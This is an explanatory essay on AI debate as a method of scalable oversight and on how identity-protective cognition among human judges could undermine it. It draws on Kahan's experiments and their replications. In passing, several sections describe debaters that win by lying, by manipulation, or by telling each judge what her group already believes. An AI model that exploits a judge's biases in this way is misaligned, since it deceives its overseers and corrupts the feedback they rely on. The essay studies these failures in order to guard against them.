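# Identity-protective cognition as a vulnerability of human judges of AI debate

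## What are AI debate and identity-protective cognition?

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, picks the winner. AI safety researchers proposed it as a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods that help people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Identity-protective cognition, a term from the psychology of political disagreement, refers to the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to whether it fits the beliefs that mark membership of one's group. The two subjects have mostly separate literatures, but they are connected because a debate's verdict depends on how the judge interprets the evidence, and on some questions people interpret evidence in line with their group's beliefs.

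### How a debate works

Developers train many AI systems on human approval. People score or compare a system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explain that this method can fail when people cannot judge the outputs reliably. Someone who cannot program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it has done one, so their approval is a useful signal. But the same person may miss a flaw in a long or technical answer, and their approval then rewards answers that only look right.

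Their proposal hands the search for flaws to a second AI system. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts each debater to win as often as it can.

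The debaters can be two copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the answer it would have opened with.

The debaters' reward depends entirely on the judge's decision, not on whether what they say is true. The proposal therefore depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, a central claim that Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. If the claim holds, a debater who opens with a falsehood loses to an opponent who exposes it, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater gains by changing strategy alone.

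### Why a weaker judge might reach the truth

An amateur Go player cannot evaluate a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals play a game, count the score at the end and learn which of them is probably stronger. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work similarly, where the opponent tests each move and the judge does something closer to counting the score.

In their example, a debater, Alice, claims to know how many primes lie below one million. The judge cannot check the total, so Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and whether the final number is prime.

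The general result comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple, fast program *H*. Given only a question *q*, the program computes *H(q)* and can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If an AI system supplies a supporting argument *x*, the program computes *H(q, x)* and can also answer questions whose answers are quick to check. If an opponent can then give any reply *y*, Alice wins only if she has an *x* for which *H(q, x, y)* is in her favour for every *y*. Each further turn adds another argument or reply for the program to consider. With enough turns, perfect debaters can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it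 takes.

Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to achieve it. The proof also assumes that *H* never errs on the small step it finally has to judge. A human judge must get that step right too, and some small steps are politically loaded.

Whether bans on carrying concealed handguns in public lower crime is a factual question that divides Americans politically. A ban might reduce crime by reducing the number of people with weapons, or increase it by leaving law-abiding people less able to defend themselves. Suppose Alice argues in a debate that bans lower crime, and reports that crime fell in three out of four cities that passed one. Bob replies that over the same years crime fell in five out of six similar cities that had no ban. Alice might answer that the cities were not so similar. If she cannot show this, the judge needs no knowledge of criminology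 to conclude that these figures count against Alice. The judge only needs to see that five sixths is more than three quarters, and to be willing to draw the conclusion.

In the original design, nobody has to defend a falsehood, since both debaters may give the same answer. Experimenters have mostly assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can count how often the judge is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges state a probability for each answer after every round and choose when to stop. A debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on that debater's answer, so debaters do best by persuading the judge. If she stops at 80 per cent for Alice's answer and 20 per cent for Bob's, Alice scores −0.32 and Bob −2.32, whichever of them is right. The judge's own score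 is the logarithm of the probability she put on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she prolonged the debate, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

### Consultancy as the comparison

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, which removes the opponent from debate, so that researchers can measure what the opponent contributes. A single expert, the consultant, argues to the judge for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions, and the consultant gets twice the space per round so that the total amount of argument matches a debate. The set-up imitates a worst case of training on human approval, in which evaluators cannot tell true outputs from false ones and the system learns to sound truthful. In the handgun example, the judge would hear only Alice or only Bob, without knowing whether the assigned answer was wrong.

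Judges in that study chose correctly 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies when skilled human debaters stood in for future AI systems. The difference disappeared when the AI model GPT-4 argued instead. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as both debaters and judges, and found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task they tried. They concede that consultancy is a weak comparison, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is worse than most real advisers. They also tested open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses the answer it will defend, to measure how much a procedure would amplify mistakes the system already makes. Debate was also compared with a judge answering alone, which is a tougher test, and it brought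 little or no improvement on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

Michael and colleagues drew their questions from science fiction stories that the judge had not read, so that judges would have to rely on the arguments. This worked, since in 91 per cent of debates the judge began within five percentage points of even odds. Using fiction also meant that no judge belonged to a group with a position on the answer.

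### What identity-protective cognition is

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to credit and dismiss evidence selectively, in patterns that reflect the beliefs predominant in their group. This is the standard definition, from *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* by Dan Kahan (2017), a legal scholar at Yale. The group may be a party or an ideological camp. In Kahan's research programme, cultural cognition, it is often a set of people who share a cultural worldview, meaning a position on two scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism.

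Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps to locate the bias. The rule is:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = revised odds

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines people reading a study that supports human-caused climate change, all of whom give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne's odds that humans are causing climate change rise from 0.5 to 1 (33 per cent) to 1.5 to 1 (60 per cent). Rita's rise from 0.01 to 1 to 0.03 to 1 (about 3 per cent). Only Daphne changes sides, although both gave the evidence the same weight. Disagreement between judges who heard the same debate therefore doesn't by itself show bias, because they may have started with different beliefs. Identity-protective cognition distorts the likelihood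 ratio. For example, a reader might give the same study a ratio of 3 if it supports their group's position, but a ratio of 1, meaning no weight, if it contradicts that position.

Researchers therefore call evidence concordant when its correct reading supports the position of the judge's own group, and discordant when it goes against that position. Bob's figures are discordant for a judge whose group favours gun control and concordant for one whose group opposes it, and swapping the two fractions would reverse these labels.

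Ordinary confirmation bias also distorts the likelihood ratio, so it is easy to mistake for identity protection. The Cultural Cognition Project (2012), Kahan's research group, describes confirmation bias as a person using her prior belief to decide how much weight to give new evidence. On Kahan's account of identity protection, her attachment to the group shapes both her prior belief and the weight she gives the evidence, so the two go together without one causing the other. People with no earlier opinion on an unfamiliar issue such as nanotechnology have nothing to confirm, but identity protection may still lead them to divide by group when they receive information about it. If somebody changes what the evidence implies for the group without changing prior beliefs, only identity protection gives people a reason to weigh the evidence differently. The two explanations are hard to tell apart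 in long-running disputes, where most people's prior beliefs already match their group's, and Kahan complains that many researchers conflate them.

The more popular explanation for public disagreement over science is ignorance, the view that people know little, rely on quick impressions and would agree if they understood the evidence. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) compares this explanation with identity protection using numeracy, a person's measured ability to understand and use numbers such as proportions and probabilities. Disagreement should shrink as numeracy rises if ignorance is the cause, but it may persist or even grow if identity is the cause, because numerate people are better at finding fault with unwelcome figures. A numerate judge is the most likely to see at once that five sixths is more than three quarters. She is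 also the most likely to ask whether the two sets of cities were comparable, and that question is fair unless she asks it only about figures she dislikes.

Most facts do not provoke identity-protective cognition. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and that on such matters people at every level of scientific understanding generally accept the best evidence. Identity-protective cognition arises when a position on a factual question comes to signal membership in a group.

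### Why people might reason this way

Someone engaged in identity-protective cognition need have no money at stake and is not aware of shading the evidence. This differs from ordinary self-interest, such as that of a gun dealer who doubts every study that would lose him trade. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) argues that the habit nevertheless often leaves the individual better off. If she is mistaken about climate change, the mistake does her almost no harm, because nothing she does as a consumer, a voter or a participant in public argument is large enough to alter the risk that she or anyone else faces. But if she breaks with her group on a belief that has come to signal loyalty, people she depends on may conclude that she is untrustworthy or stupid. Kahan and colleagues add that she may also face stigma and lose economic opportunities. When everybody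 reasons this way, a society is slow to recognise the dangers it faces, and no single person can improve matters by changing her own mind.

This argument explains why the habit would benefit people, but showing that they have it takes experiments. The argument also fits a citizen better than the judge of an AI debate. The judge's verdict may help to train a system that many people will use, so her errors can have consequences, and her friends may never learn how she decided. However, Kahan holds that the motive works unconsciously, so it could persist in a setting where it no longer brings any benefit.

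### A method that depends on a leaning judge

Irving and colleagues raised a version of the problem in their original proposal. They asked whether a debater could change the judge's mind if the opponent opened with a falsehood the judge already believed. Their concern was belief bias, which is judging arguments by one's prior beliefs instead of their logic. They listed several possible remedies: randomly chosen judges could vote, better judges could count for more, instructions or practice might help, and developers could learn which questions people cannot judge. Voting works when judges err in different directions, but it does much less against systematic judge error, which leans in a predictable direction, because judges who share a bias will mostly make the same mistakes.

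A common worry about debate is that rewarding a debater for winning also rewards it for lying and manipulation. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, answers that one has to rely on the other debater to point this out. That is reasonable if the judge gives the rebuttal its proper weight. But if the rebuttal is discordant with the judge's identity and she assigns it a likelihood ratio of 1, it does not change her belief. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for another way of training AI systems on human feedback, had already asked whether truth keeps its advantage outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

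*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate could correct a judge's bias if she is willing to adjust when someone reveals it, but could make her judgments worse if she welcomes whatever reinforces it, because the best strategy would then be to be convincing and wrong. The paper also suggests that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, though this is only an intuition. Identity-protective cognition makes such a threshold harder to apply, because a person's ability then depends on the question. The same judge might be well above the threshold for questions about a science fiction story, and fall below it for questions about handguns only when the correct answer conflicts with her group's beliefs. Researchers have begun to run debates on contested subjects, including the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*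 (2025). They need to know whether an opponent's arguments can still move judges towards the truth when their judgments are biased towards their group's beliefs, or whether training will teach both debaters to tell each judge what her group already believes.

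## What did the cultural cognition experiments find?

To test for identity-protective cognition, researchers have to decide which group a person belongs to before they see how that person treats the evidence. They can use party membership, but Kahan's research group has more often used cultural worldviews because its account of why groups disagree about danger comes from anthropology.

### How the worldview scales work

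In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear the dangers that discredit ways of life they dislike. For example, someone who resents inequality and distrusts big business readily believes that industry is poisoning rivers, because this would justify restraining it, while someone who admires commerce has a reason to doubt it. Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Grid" is how much rank, sex and other fixed roles determine what people may do, and "group" is how much people depend on a collective and answer to it.

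Kahan's group turned the two dimensions into questionnaire scales, hierarchy to egalitarianism for grid and individualism to communitarianism for group. A common short version has six statements per scale, and people mark how strongly they agree with each, usually from 1 to 6. These are four of the statements:

- "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" (individualist)
- "Sometimes government needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves" (communitarian)
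- "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" (hierarchical)
- "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal" (egalitarian)

A person's score is the average of their answers, after reversing the answers to statements that point the other way. Someone who answers 5 to the first statement and 2 to the second scores 5 on both for individualism, because the 2 is reversed to 7 − 2 = 5. Someone who scores above the sample average on both hierarchy and individualism is labeled a hierarchical individualist, and the other three combinations have their own labels. Researchers use the labels mainly for presentation and usually analyze the scores themselves, because the labels don't distinguish someone just above the average from someone at the extreme.

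The scales address an older complaint about reliability. Karl Dake, who made the first widely used questionnaire for the theory around 1990, gave each way of life its own scale. One person could then score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and answers to statements on the same scale were often inconsistent. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also found that such scales explained only a small part of the differences in how people rated risks. Kahan's group uses two scales that each run between opposites, so nobody can score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. In American samples, the answers are also consistent enough to meet the usual standard, a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7 (a measure of how consistently the items on a scale go together). However, the group wrote the statements for Americans, and they may not sort people elsewhere. The redesign also departs from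 Douglas, whose scheme has fatalists where Kahan's has hierarchical individualists.

A harder objection is that the scales may only measure left and right under other names. The statements sound like political opinions, and Americans who score high on hierarchy and individualism tend to be conservative. The scales may add little on climate change, where both divide people in the same direction as party does. Kahan and colleagues sorted people by political outlook in their numeracy experiment. The scales should be most useful where people on the same side of politics disagree, as hierarchical communitarians and hierarchical individualists might about abortion. The protest experiment described below gives this some support, since those two groups differed by 23 percentage points when they believed they were watching an abortion protest.

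### The white-male effect

In American surveys, white men worry less than women and minorities about many hazards, from pollution and handguns to blood transfusions and red meat. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, reviewed the usual explanations for this white-male effect and found each inadequate. Better information does not explain the gap, because it persists among people with the same education, and men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in risk assessment. The idea that women worry more because they care for others does not explain why African American men rate risks much as women do. Feeling politically powerless explains part of the gap, but race and gender still predict people's answers after researchers control for it.

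Earlier work had traced the effect to a minority of white men who rated almost every risk as very low. They made up about 30 per cent of the white men in a 1994 study by Flynn, Slovic and Mertz. They also tended to hold individualistic and anti-egalitarian attitudes, which suggested that worldview mattered more than race or gender.

Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 Americans on their worldviews and their perceptions of risk. Race and gender influenced those perceptions only in combination with worldviews that give men and women, or white people and minorities, different roles in the supposedly dangerous activity. The Cultural Cognition Project has therefore renamed the pattern a "white male hierarch individualist effect".

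For example, on this explanation, in communities where men gain standing as hunters and protectors of their families, a claim that guns are dangerous threatens men's standing more than women's, so men have more reason to reject it. Kahan and colleagues argued that women, African Americans and white men with egalitarian and communitarian views also face identity threats, but over other risks.

The explanation fits the survey results, but a survey cannot establish it. The researchers gave people no evidence to weigh, so the hierarchical men may simply have heard different facts or trusted different friends. In Bayesian terms, the survey shows that people's current odds differ by worldview, but not that they would assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. Showing that would require an experiment in which everyone sees the same material and the researchers change only what it implies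 for each group.

### Who counts as an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) ran such an experiment with 1,500 American adults in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They asked each participant to imagine a friend who was trying to make up his mind about a disputed risk and was thinking of reading a book on it. The participant saw the author's photograph and curriculum vitae. Each of the three fictional authors had a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. One wrote about climate change, another about burying nuclear waste and the third about laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

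All the readers saw the same credentials, but each was randomly assigned one of two excerpts from the book. In one, the author argued that the risk was high, and in the other, he argued that it was low. The readers then said whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

When the climate change author argued that the risk was high, people with hierarchical and individualistic views were over 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian and communitarian views to call him an expert. When he argued that the evidence was unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to call him an expert. These gaps are statistical estimates that hold other characteristics constant. Readers also divided sharply over the handgun author, and less sharply over the nuclear waste author.

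The researchers also asked participants what most expert scientists believed about each issue, and the answers again followed worldview. No group was consistently closer to the National Academy of Sciences. Egalitarian communitarians tended to agree with the Academy that human activity was warming the planet, but hierarchical individualists were more likely to share its view that deep underground storage of nuclear waste was safe. The Academy's reviewers had found the evidence on concealed handguns inconclusive, but many people in both groups thought that scientists shared their own view. Kahan and colleagues suggest that if people recognise scientists as experts mainly when those scientists agree with their group, the experts they later recall will mostly be on their side. They can then sincerely believe that they are following the scientific consensus.

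This matters for AI debate because judges often cannot check a technical claim themselves. If Alice cites a criminologist at a leading university to support her claim that handgun bans lower crime, his credentials should help a judge who knows no criminology, but they will help very little if the judge decides whether he is an expert based on his conclusion.

However, some of the gap could arise without any bias in favour of a group. Consider a reader who is 95 per cent sure that climate change is dangerous. She thinks experts are right about such questions 90 per cent of the time and others only half the time, and the author's credentials make her 80 per cent sure that he is an expert. If he says climate change is harmless, Bayes' theorem lowers her confidence in his expertise to 53 per cent. If he says it is dangerous, her confidence rises to 87 per cent. A reader who is 95 per cent sure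 that it is harmless, but otherwise shares her assumptions, would differ from her by 34 points about the same man, although both used the same rule.

These figures are invented, and other assumptions would produce a larger or smaller gap, but they illustrate why the ratings alone cannot separate identity from prior belief. A better test is how much the reader changes her mind. On the same assumptions, the author who disagrees with her should still reduce her confidence that climate change is dangerous from 95 to about 81 per cent, so it would be a mistake to dismiss him and stay at 95. The experiment measured people's opinions of the author, but not how far he changed their minds.

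### One video, two protests

*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) examined how people judge something they can see for themselves, rather than credentials. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against police who had broken up their demonstration. The police claimed that the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building, while the protesters claimed that they had only argued passionately. Both sides agreed that the key evidence was a video, which the jurors watched.

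Half of the 202 American adults in the study believed the video showed people protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The others believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then excluded openly gay people from the armed forces. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that reproduced both versions, noted that the footage was the same except for edits that changed what people were protesting about. The researchers had cut the scenes from 90 minutes of film taken when the Westboro Church, a group known for preaching against gay people, visited Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew large counter-demonstrations. They checked beforehand with professional judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story.

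The table gives the percentage of each group who said that the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

| Worldview | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39 | 74 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62 | 83 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56 | 35 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76 | 45 |

People with the same worldview gave different answers about the same scene when they believed the protesters' cause was different. Hierarchical communitarians were 35 points more likely to see blocking at the recruitment centre than at the clinic, while egalitarian individualists were 31 points more likely to see it at the clinic. Answers to other factual questions, such as whether protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces, followed similar patterns.

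The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. If the groups were about equal in size, each figure in the table comes from roughly 25 people and could easily be off by ten points. The 21-point shifts in the two middle rows would be weak evidence on their own, but they are more convincing because all four groups moved in the direction expected from their values.

Prior belief is also a less plausible explanation here than it was for the expert ratings, because most people know nothing in advance about whether these particular protesters blocked anybody. They may still have expectations about people who protest at abortion clinics, and it can be reasonable to use those expectations when a scene is ambiguous. The word "blocking" is vague too, so two people could notice the same movements and disagree about whether they counted as blocking.

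Some participants may also have known what they saw and reported something else out of loyalty. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed Americans photographs of the crowds at the 2009 and 2017 presidential inaugurations and asked which contained more people. About 15 per cent of Donald Trump's voters chose the visibly emptier photograph, taken at his inauguration, compared with about 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters. Many of the 15 per cent were probably expressing support for him. Misreporting and sincere misperception have the same immediate effect on AI debaters in training, because the debaters learn from the verdict the judge gives. The two problems may need different remedies, since paying judges for accuracy could discourage misreporting without correcting misperception.

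The experiment was based on a rule under the First Amendment, the American constitution's protection of free speech, that officials may stop protesters from obstructing people but may not stop them because their message is offensive. Jurors therefore have to judge the protesters' behaviour and ignore their cause, much as a judge of AI debate has to assess an argument and ignore whether she likes its conclusion. Kahan and colleagues found that people had difficulty with this even when the evidence was a short video that required no technical knowledge.

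### How large is the bias, and is it equal on both sides?

The three studies above come from one research group, but many others have tested whether people judge information by its political implications. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined the results of 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. It defined partisan bias as evaluating otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's political beliefs or allegiances. In a typical design, two groups read about studies that use the same methods but reach opposite conclusions, and then rate the quality of the research.

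The average correlation between politically welcome information and a favourable evaluation was *r* = 0.245, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a difference of about half a standard deviation, by the standard conversion *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). If ratings follow a bell curve, a person who reads a welcome version will give a higher rating than a person who reads an unwelcome one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Bias of this size could decide many close debates, and the expert experiment suggests that it can be much larger on the most divisive subjects.

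Ditto and colleagues found almost the same average bias for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255), and concluded that the two sides were about equally biased. Baron and Jost (2019) objected in *False Equivalence* that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, often in ways that made a difference between left and right unlikely to appear. A researcher who wants to show that people in general are biased will look for an issue that provokes both sides. An equal average across such issues does not show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased across all of politics.

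In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that the experiments covered many of the central disputes in American politics, and that a fair comparison has to give both sides a similar motive and opportunity to be biased. This defends the individual comparisons well, but it implies that the result depends on which issues people are judging. In more recent work on protests, Reimer (2025) found that conservatives considered the same actions somewhat more acceptable when the protesters wanted to restrict abortion than when they opposed restrictions, but considered actions for and against defunding the police equally unacceptable. Reimer asked about approval, not about what protesters had done, so the result does not bear directly on disputes over facts. It is still a reason to doubt that one average describes a group's bias on every subject. A panel with equal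 numbers of liberal and conservative judges could therefore lean one way on abortion and not at all on policing.

Baron and Jost's second objection was that the experiments may not have measured bias at all. They argued that someone with good reasons for a belief may rationally doubt a study that contradicts it, as the reader in the climate example doubted the author. Without a standard of accuracy, a difference in ratings does not show who is making a mistake. Ditto and colleagues answered that they had selected the designs least open to this explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople would regard the behaviour as biased. The appeal to common opinion is weak, because the disagreement is about whether that opinion is correct. The choice of designs is a better reply, but it only reduces the problem.

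The difference matters for AI debate. Enough good evidence from Bob will persuade a judge who doubts his handgun figures only because of a strong prior belief, but it won't persuade a judge who gives discordant evidence no weight. Researchers can get closer to separating these cases by giving people a problem with a demonstrably correct answer and counting errors instead of comparing opinions. Kahan and colleagues did this in their numeracy experiment.

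## Are more numerate people more biased about political data?

Kahan and colleagues released their numeracy experiment as a working paper in 2013 and published it in *Behavioural Public Policy* in 2017. They reported that people read a table of figures more accurately when the correct reading fit their political identity, and that this identity effect was larger among people who were good with numbers. Researchers call the second claim motivated numeracy, because it implies that numerate people use their skill selectively.

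Later studies have mostly supported the identity effect but have mostly failed to find motivated numeracy. The difference matters when choosing judges for AI debates. If only the identity effect is real, numerate judges will lean towards their own side but should still make fewer mistakes than less numerate people. If motivated numeracy is also real, numerate judges from opposing parties will disagree more about the same figures than less numerate judges would.

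### The skin cream and the handgun ban

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults, who took part online in spring 2013. They reported their party and ideology, which the researchers combined into a single left-right scale, and took a nine-question numeracy test. A typical question on such tests is how many of 1,000 people will win a lottery if each has a 1 per cent chance. Three of the nine questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an intuitive but wrong answer, so the score also reflected willingness to check a first impression. Participants answered an average of 3.7 questions correctly.

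Each participant then interpreted the results of one fictional study. In one version, researchers gave a new skin cream to some patients with a rash and not to others, and counted how many in each group got better or worse over two weeks.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not.

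Most people take one of two shortcuts with tables like this. Some compare the 223 cream users who improved with the 75 who got worse, which ignores how many patients improve without the cream. Others compare the 223 with the 107 who improved without the cream, which ignores that more than twice as many patients used it as went without. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts wrongly suggest the cream works. To get the right answer, participants had to compare the rates. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 improved (74.8 per cent), while 107 of the 128 who went without it improved (83.6 per cent), so users were more likely to get worse.

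A second version swapped the column headings, so that the same counts showed the cream helping. The other two versions used the same counts for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime fell or rose in the following year. In one, crime fell in 74.8 per cent of the cities with a ban and 83.6 per cent of those without one, which is evidence against the ban. These rates are almost the same as Alice's three quarters and Bob's five sixths in the handgun debate. In the other, the headings were swapped, so the figures favoured the ban.

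### What each explanation predicts

The experiment compared two explanations, ignorance and identity protection. Both imply that more numerate people will do better on the skin cream problem, which has no political meaning. Only identity protection implies that numeracy could push liberals and conservatives further apart on handguns.

The reason is that the problem has a tempting wrong answer. If a glance at the table suggests that bans raise crime, a numerate liberal who supports gun control dislikes the answer, keeps working and discovers that the rates show the opposite. If a glance suggests that bans lower crime, she is satisfied, stops and gets the problem wrong. A less numerate liberal makes the same mistake when she likes the quick answer, and when she dislikes it, she may look again but fail to work out the right one. Numeracy should therefore help people when the correct answer fits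 their politics and do little for them when it doesn't, which would widen the gap between the parties.

### What the experiment found

The problem was hard, and 59 per cent of participants got it wrong. In the skin cream versions, even those in the top half for numeracy were right only 48 per cent of the time, though roughly the top tenth were right 75 per cent of the time. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on these versions. In the handgun versions, the top tenth were right only 57 per cent of the time.

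The researchers then used a statistical model to compare a typical liberal Democrat with a typical conservative Republican at two levels of numeracy. Among people with three correct answers on the numeracy test, those whose politics fit the correct reading were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among people with seven correct answers, the gap was 45 points.

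The next table gives the model's estimate of how many percentage points more likely a highly numerate person was to be right than a less numerate person of the same party.

| | Correct answer concordant | Correct answer discordant |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

The advantage averaged about 26 points when the answer was concordant and 7 when it was discordant, and this difference accounts for the 20-point growth in the gap. Kahan and colleagues also used this pattern to argue that people were not just giving their party's answer without looking at the table. If they had been, less numerate partisans would have done as well as numerate ones whenever their party's answer was correct.

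The evidence for the identity effect was fairly strong, since even at low numeracy the 25-point gap had a margin of error of only 10 points. The evidence for motivated numeracy was much weaker, because the 20-point growth had a margin of 16 points and could have been as small as 4. The advantages of 11 and 3 points in the discordant column had margins of 20 and 16 points respectively, so numeracy may have helped noticeably there too.

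The study had few highly numerate participants. The top tenth was about 110 people. Around 55 of them would have seen a handgun problem, or about 14 from each side of politics for each version. The researchers fitted their model to everyone's answers, so the estimate does not rest on those few people alone, but it does depend on the shape of the fitted curve, which they chose after looking at the results.

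The part of the model that tests for motivated numeracy had a z-score of 2.17, slightly above the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. If the true effect is exactly as large as this estimate, a rough calculation gives an identical experiment on another 1,111 people only about a 58 per cent chance of reaching that threshold. One failed replication would therefore be weak evidence against motivated numeracy, but a long run of failures would be hard to explain if the effect were that large.

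### The replications

Other researchers have since used the same kind of problem with different people and topics. Ballarini and Sloman (2017, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*) tested students at Brown University. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020, *Interpreting Politically-Charged Numerical Information*) varied the difficulty of the tables. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*) asked Americans about the pandemic. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*) used five topics and a large representative sample. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*) asked people in Britain about rules to cut carbon dioxide emissions.

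| Study | Sample | Political topics | Identity effect | Did it grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 US adults | Handgun ban | Yes | Yes, from 25 to 45 points |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 76 US students, 55 in the main analysis | Gun control, police training, affirmative action | Yes | No |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 online workers | Gun control, health care, welfare, climate change | Yes | No |
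| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 US adults | Four COVID-19 topics | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 US adults | Gun control, health care, immigration, policing, taxation | Yes, 9.3 points | No (interaction 0.002) |
| Hutmacher and colleagues | 556 and 1,198 UK adults | Rules on carbon dioxide emissions | Small effect of attitude, none of left–right politics | Unclear in the smaller sample, no in the larger |

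Stagnaro and colleagues also counted the earlier attempts by independent teams to reproduce motivated numeracy. One, in Australia, had succeeded, six had failed and three had mixed results. A count like this gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and the result depends on how success is defined. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* that they had reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect" in Western Europe, but also that highly numerate people there were no more polarized than others. Stagnaro and colleagues count this as a failure, which is right if motivated numeracy means that polarization increases with numeracy.

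### An early failure and the reply to it

Ballarini and Sloman gave each student nine problems, six of them political. They dropped the problems that nearly everyone had solved and one on taxing coal, about which the students had no strong views. This left three political topics and two neutral ones. Among students who simply answered the questions, the more numerate half were 25 percentage points more accurate on concordant problems than on discordant ones, and the less numerate half were 26 points more accurate.

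Kahan disputed that this was a failed replication. In August 2017 he complained to Ballarini and Sloman that their sample was too small and varied too little in numeracy and ideology, in a message reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog. He and Peters made their case publicly in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017). According to Stagnaro and colleagues, the original team argues that a fair test needs a large sample that reflects the range of ordinary Americans, and that small convenience samples may explain the failures. The team also reported similar results from another large online sample, although this was not an independent test.

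In *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a guest post on the website of Kahan's project, Brandt explains why the sample mattered so much. Only 1 per cent of the students were conservative. The students averaged 6.25 correct answers on the nine numeracy questions, so there were few people with low numeracy to compare with the rest. Giving each student several problems helps researchers measure differences between problems, but numeracy and politics vary between people, and measuring those differences precisely takes more people.

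This is a good objection. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that they might have had too few participants to detect motivated numeracy, so their result is weak evidence against it. The objection weakens their evidence for an identity effect less, because they detected that effect despite the small sample, though almost entirely among liberals.

Some of the students in their study had to choose between written interpretations of the data before answering. For a table, one interpretation compared the rates correctly and the others used the shortcuts. The gap between concordant and discordant problems was 3 points among the more numerate students in this group and 11 among the less numerate, compared with 25 and 26 for those who saw no interpretations. Bob could similarly point out the correct comparison in a debate, and a numerate judge might then accept it even if she disliked the conclusion.

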